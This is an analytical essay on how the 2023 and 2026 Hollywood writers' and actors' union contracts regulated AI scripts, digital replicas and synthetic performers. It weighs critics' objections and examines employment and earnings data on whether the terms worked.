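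AI may also be less useful to professionals than the article supposes. Kinder cites an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which AI help improved the work of less creative writers but had no measurable effect on the work of those who were already highly creative. Guild members earn their living by being better than amateurs, so a tool that narrows that gap could lower the price of their skill even while it helps them.

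The comparison to the printers is harder to dismiss. They lost because journalists could do the typesetting themselves. The studios still needed the striking writers and actors in 2023, but a union whose employers had software that could do its members' whole job would be in the printers' position.

Merchant also lacks a full answer to the objection that automation can benefit consumers. Bateman argued that a good translation device would delight travelers whatever it did to interpreters, and said that the friendly, well-paying food co-op in his own neighborhood had become too expensive for him. Merchant welcomed AI where it opened a new market, as it has for tourists who would never have hired an interpreter. But he said that how to strike the balance when AI undercuts existing work was "a million dollar question."

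Other critics think the guild gave too much away. Grindley (2025), in *A Pyrrhic Victory?*, argues that the contract tries to limit AI in some places but assumes in others that companies and writers will use it, which undermines the limits. This is correct, since a rule on pay for reworking an AI draft assumes that there will be AI drafts. But the studios had refused a ban, and a pay rule at least made the practice more expensive. Raphael Bob-Waksberg, the creator of *BoJack Horseman*, told Kinder that writers did not want to stop innovation but needed to "hold the keys." Article 72 still leaves that control with the company.

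### Too early to matter

Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, thought in the first days of the strike that a ban on AI scripts would make little practical difference for years. He pointed out that studios already had thousands of mediocre amateur scripts to choose from, and that a model trained on old text would be slow to pick up what audiences cared about now. He imagined a writer in 2033 typing in bullet points, getting back five or ten drafts and refining the best one.

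Lee's timetable was too slow. By April 2024, Brookings reported that software was generating entire scripts on its own, though they were still rudimentary. Lee was also asking when AI could replace a writer, while the guild's most immediate fear was about the fee for fixing a bad draft.

Lee himself gave the best reply to his objection. If AI was not going to matter much for a few years, the studios could concede the point without giving up much, and the writers would enter later negotiations in a stronger position. He was about half right about the studios. They refused to bargain over AI for months, which several executives later admitted may have been a mistake, according to Brookings. Once they began to bargain over it, they seem to have given way on AI sooner than on staffing.

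### A best-case scenario

Kinder herself describes the writers' success as "something of a best-case scenario," won by an effective union in a unionized industry and a union town. The writers were also lucky that the actors' contract ran out ten weeks into their strike, because the actors' walkout shut down much of the production that had continued. Public opinion helped too. In a Gallup poll that August, 72 percent of Americans sided with the writers and 19 percent with the studios. The writers were good at publicity, and an anonymous executive helped their case by telling a reporter that the plan was to wait until union members started losing their homes.

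Copyright gave the studios a reason to settle. The US Copyright Office holds that only human work qualifies for copyright, so a studio that filmed an AI-generated script might have been unable to stop others from copying it. Even Techdirt thought this legal uncertainty would protect guild members better than anything else. Employers in customer service or finance seldom need copyright in what their staff produce, and Kinder expects workers there to have a harder fight. But copyright cannot fully explain why the studios settled, because the actors won their consent rules without much obvious help from it.

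The weakness of the software in 2023 is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the deal. Bob-Waksberg said the studios would choose writers over machines because "they know the machines aren't good enough to completely replace us right now." That gave the guild a good reason to act when it did, but a union starting later, against better software, might not get the same terms.

Only 10 percent of American workers, and 6 percent of those in the private sector, belonged to a union in 2023, and the share was lower still in the three industries most exposed to AI. Merchant had seen this difficulty in May of that year among illustrators, who were already losing work to image generators but had far less organized power than the writers. Three illustrators brought a class-action lawsuit instead, and more than 2,700 people signed an open letter asking newsrooms not to publish AI illustrations.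 In 2026 he proposed rebuilding union membership, which he conceded would be a slog.

Kinder also wants changes to labor law, including bargaining across whole industries and German-style works councils, through which elected employees influence how a company uses technology. When she wrote, federal labor bills had stalled in the Senate, and she thought states were more likely to act. Industry-wide bargaining may matter as much as union membership, because few American unions have it. If a call-center union won the writers' terms from one company, that company would have to compete with others that had not agreed to them.

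## How the clauses worked and were renegotiated, 2024 to 2026

The writers' guild designed Article 72 for cases where a studio hands a writer an AI draft. In 2025 its magazine, *Written By*, reported that the guild had met with every major studio individually, as the contract provides, and had seen no evidence that any of them was generating written material with AI or assigning writers to work from it.

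It is hard to know how much the clause contributed to this. The pay rule may have worked by removing the saving on the first writer's fee, but studios may also have found the AI drafts too poor to use or worried about copyright. The guild also depends on what companies and members tell it. If an executive works out a plot with a chatbot and then describes it aloud to a writer, the disclosure rule would probably not apply, because the executive has handed over no written material.

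The WGA asks members who encounter AI at work to contact its research department. It also tells them to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings, because a transcript gives the company free written material. The union's list of its actions on AI, updated in November 2026, includes letters, court briefs and bills but no arbitration over Article 72. This is weak evidence that no arbitration took place, since the list covers policy work and the parties could have settled a claim quietly.

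The guild was much more public about training, which the 2023 contract had left unresolved. On December 11, 2024, it wrote to the chief executives of Warner Bros. Discovery, Disney, Paramount Global, NBCUniversal, Sony, Netflix and Amazon MGM Studios, asking them to stop what it called AI companies' theft of writers' work. *Written By* summarized the message as "come off the sidelines." The union was in the odd position of urging employers to defend their own property. It has since joined briefs supporting other copyright owners, including Thomson Reuters in 2025 and The New York Times in October 2026.

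Meanwhile, some executives were working out how they wanted to use the software. *Hollywood's Secret AI Plan; Disney's 'Edgy' Tinker Bell Era; DGA v. WGA* (Brower, 2026) describes private meetings of executives and creatives led by the producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, a dean at the American Film Institute. The group's proposed guidelines, called "Human Generative Workflows," became public in August 2026, but the names of most participants did not. The proposal addresses how to use the software, which the union contracts mostly leave to the companies.

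### Jobs lost to the slump

The WGA (2025) told members that series under its contract employed 1,319 fewer writers in the 2023–24 season than in the one before, and that about 37 percent fewer such series aired. TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes* gives the number of jobs left as 1,819.

Most of that loss came from the fall in the number of series. If each remaining series had employed as many writers as before, 37 percent of the jobs would have disappeared. The actual loss was 42 percent, so the average staff shrank by about 8 percent. AI could have contributed to the smaller staffs, but so could tighter budgets. Junior jobs fell by 46 percent and senior ones by 40 percent. This could mean that software was doing beginners' work, or only that producers were keeping their most experienced people.

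Earnings from film writing have been falling for longer. By the WGA's figures, screenwriters in the western guild earned $399 million in the first nine months of 2019, $357 million in the same months of 2022 and $334 million in 2024. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT's release. The number of working screenwriters dropped faster after 2022, by 15 percent in two years, but average earnings among those still working rose by about a tenth. The guild's data do not show whether AI contributed to these changes.

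The guild blamed the television losses on viewers canceling cable, the streaming companies' retreat after years of overexpansion, and the studios' refusal to settle earlier in 2023, but did not list AI. Similarly, Miranda Banks, a media scholar who co-wrote a book on streaming's effect on Hollywood workers, said at a panel covered in UCI School of Social Ecology's *Rewriting Hollywood’s digital script* that AI "crashed into an industry already fractured by the streaming gold rush." In July 2026, the guild sued over Paramount's $111 billion merger with Warner Bros., warning in the complaint quoted by Techdirt that writers would have fewer buyers, and so lower pay and fewer jobs.

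Work had not recovered by 2025, when 27 percent fewer members of the Writers Guild of America West reported any earnings than at the 2022 peak, according to a Deadline report summarized in WorldPing's *TV &amp; Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time*. None of these figures isolates an effect of AI or supports the idea that the 2023 clauses saved jobs.

### The claim that AI use doubled

In *Dream Machine*, a self-published book on AI in the creative industries, Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) report that the share of screenwriters using AI rose from 34 to 68 percent after the strike. If true, this would suggest that the contract had made the tools respectable. They name no survey, but their works cited include Laper's *Why AI Screenplay Editors Are Taking Over Hollywood in 2025* (2025), a marketing post with the same two numbers.

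Laper's figures are not reliable evidence. The company sells AI screenwriting software, and its post ends with an invitation to try the product. The post gives no sample, date or method for the figures. It also lists a contract requirement that a human "substantially contribute," which Article 72 does not contain.

An actual survey of Nordic screenwriters gives a lower figure. Nordisk Film and TV Fond's *Nordic screenwriters seem sceptical towards AI* reports that just over 40 percent of the more than 220 respondents used AI tools in their work. The questionnaire went to all members of the Nordic writers' guilds as part of the fund's 2024 program on AI. People with strong views may have been more likely to answer, and Nordic writers do not work under the American contract. In February 2025, *Understanding Screenwriters’ Practices, Attitudes, and Future Expectations in Human-AI Co-Creation*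 reported that knowledge of how writers used AI at each stage of their work was still limited.

### The writers settle for health care

The guild and the AMPTP announced a tentative deal on April 4, 2026, after less than a month of talks (Ulaby, 2026, *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*). The old contract had nearly four weeks left. The new one lasts four years instead of three, until May 1, 2030. The studios had pushed for five, according to Screen Daily.

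The guild's most urgent problem was its health fund. Fewer writers were working, and the cost of in-network care had risen by 13 percent a year since 2019. Writers qualified for coverage by earning $46,759 a year, but a writer had to earn nearly $190,000 for contributions to match the average cost of care. TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* puts the fund's losses over 2023 and 2024 at $122 million and attributes them partly to work lost because of the strike. The strike therefore left the guild with less room to improve on the AI terms it had won.

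According to the WGA's summary, the 2026 deal should bring the fund at least $321 million over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. The companies' contribution rate rises from 13 percent of covered earnings to 16.75 percent. Members will also pay more. Single writers, who had paid no premium, will owe at least $75 a month under the main plan from 2027, and the earnings needed to qualify will rise to $53,773.

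The same summary covers AI in two sentences. The contract keeps all the 2023 AI terms and adds one duty. If a company licenses scripts, or the films and series made from them, to train a commercial generative AI system, it must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers.

The company does not have to pay writers anything, and the guild gets no veto. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* fairly described the change as making such licenses "slightly more onerous." Notice could still be useful, because the guild will now learn of at least some licenses it might want to challenge.

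The guild won more on writers' ordinary pay. Most minimums rise by 1.5 percent in the first year and 3 percent in each of the next three. A new minimum of $57,500 applies when a studio hires someone to replace substantially all of an existing high-budget screenplay. More writers hired for a first draft also get a guaranteed second paid step.

### Synthetic performers and the "Tilly tax"

The actors had a more visible threat to bargain over. In September 2025 the company Particle6 presented Tilly Norwood, a wholly synthetic "actress," at the Zurich Film Festival, and said talent agencies were already discussing representation. SAG-AFTRA responded that Norwood was not an actor but "a character generated by a computer program" (quoted in Woodbridge and O'Hare). The 2023 contract required only notice and bargaining for such a character.

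The union was expected to respond by proposing a fee, soon nicknamed the "Tilly tax." A production that used a synthetic performer would pay into a compensation fund whatever it would have paid a union member for the role. The logic is similar to that of the writers' pay rule. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, two studio sources said the fee was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios had resisted AI terms for writers in 2023 for much the same reason.

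The two sides instead agreed on a test for using synthetic performers. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and state that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. That value is judged against using a digital replica as well as a live actor. A producer who argues that a stunt is too dangerous for a person would therefore have to explain why a replica of a consenting, paid actor could not do it.

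A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must follow a fixed schedule of notice and bargaining. If the union thinks the producer has broken the terms, it can go to arbitration and seek damages, which are not limited to what an actor would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month. He argues that companies will avoid the risk because "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent."

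He may be right, but the deterrent depends on what arbitrators do. For a role that would have paid an actor $10,000, the tax would have cost the producer $10,000 every time. If the producer thinks the union would win half of such cases, arbitration has the same expected cost only if the average award when the union wins is $20,000, leaving aside delay and legal fees. The contract permits awards of that size but does not guarantee them, and it does not define "significant additional value." The new test does require a producer to justify using a synthetic performer, which the tax would not have done. It is a clear improvement on the 2023 terms, though less predictable than the tax.

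The replica rules changed in more places, and the changes are a fair guide to where the union thought the 2023 wording was weak.

| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from a film's own footage, without a scan | Not spelled out | Same rules as a replica made with the performer's participation |
| Alterations that stay within what was "scripted" | No consent; which script counts left unclear | Only a script the performer had by the last day of performing the scene counts |
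| Independently created replica | Consent; pay negotiated, no minimum | At least the day-performer rate, plus any residuals a live actor would get |
| Replica used to dub a performance into another language | No consent | Consent, if filming starts on or after July 1, 2027 |
| Replica used during a strike | No specific ban | Banned where the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |
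| Reason for scanning a performer | None required | An "articulable business reason," which the producer need not volunteer |

The actors also got a notice rule for AI training. According to the Association of Talent Agents, it applies only when a producer is paid to license performances to an unaffiliated company for training a commercially available, public-facing system. A studio would not have to give notice under this rule if it trained a private model on its own films or licensed them to a sister company.

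### Did the unions settle for too little?

The WGA (2026) announced on April 24 that writers had ratified their contract by 4,282 votes to 456. That was 90 percent approval, but only 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, down from 8,525 in 2023. The actors' vote closed on June 4 with 91.42 percent in favor, up from 78 percent in 2023. *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports turnout of about 19 percent, half the 2023 level. Roughly one eligible actor in six therefore voted yes. Turnout might have been low because members were content or resigned, or just because there was no strike to end.

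The harshest criticism comes from the far left. World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) says the unions "abjectly surrendered" and act as extensions of management. It was responding to a Hollywood Reporter article that attributed the quiet talks to falling employment, the unions' need for health funding and new leaders on both sides. The Reporter's explanation also seems to me the better one for the AI terms, because a union whose members are short of work and whose health plan is losing money cannot very credibly threaten a long strike.

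The unions defended the deals by pointing to what they had won. Michele Mulroney, president of the Writers Guild of America West, said writers had put the health fund on a sustainable path "in the face of industry contraction." In SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the union's president, Sean Astin, calls the actors' contract "a very strong deal." It includes 3 percent annual raises. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that it also merges two pension plans that had stayed separate since SAG and AFTRA combined in 2012.

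The length of the contracts is a more serious objection than the charge of surrender. In 2023 the writers' negotiators thought three years was too long to go without AI terms, yet in 2026 both unions accepted four-year contracts that leave payment for AI training unresolved. SAG-AFTRA says the studios asked for the extra year and that it agreed only after they made it worthwhile. The actors can at least raise each synthetic performer as a new case before 2030. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that this allows discussion "in real time on real projects" and prepares for firmer rules in the next contract. The writers' regular meetings and new notices give them less to bargain with.

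### Beyond film and television

The actors' AI terms have been adopted most readily in their own union's other contracts. SAG-AFTRA's video game performers went on strike in July 2024, mainly over AI, and ratified a contract a year later. Like the film agreement, it requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas, but it also lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. The film and television contract got its own strike rule only in 2026, and that rule may have been modeled on the video game contract.

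The studios refused a "Tilly tax" on synthetic performers, but advertisers, who employ the same actors, accepted one for commercials. TheWrap mentions the tax and reports that the union expects it to discourage the use of synthetic performers in commercials, much as the bargaining rule should in film.

In journalism, the PEN Guild's contract at Politico, which Merchant admires, requires management to give notice before it introduces AI, an earlier stage than Article 72 regulates. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract's AI terms by launching tools without the required notice. A notice rule is easier to enforce in one newsroom, where the staff can see a new product appear, than across an industry where a producer might use a chatbot in private.

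The Writers Guild of America West has also faced the issue as an employer. When its members ratified the 2026 contract, its staff had been on strike for two months. TheWrap lists AI protections among the staff's demands, along with pay scales and a promotion system. Because several issues were in dispute, the strike does not show that the guild refused its staff AI terms like those it had won from the studios in Article 72, but the staff evidently thought they needed AI protections even when working for the union.
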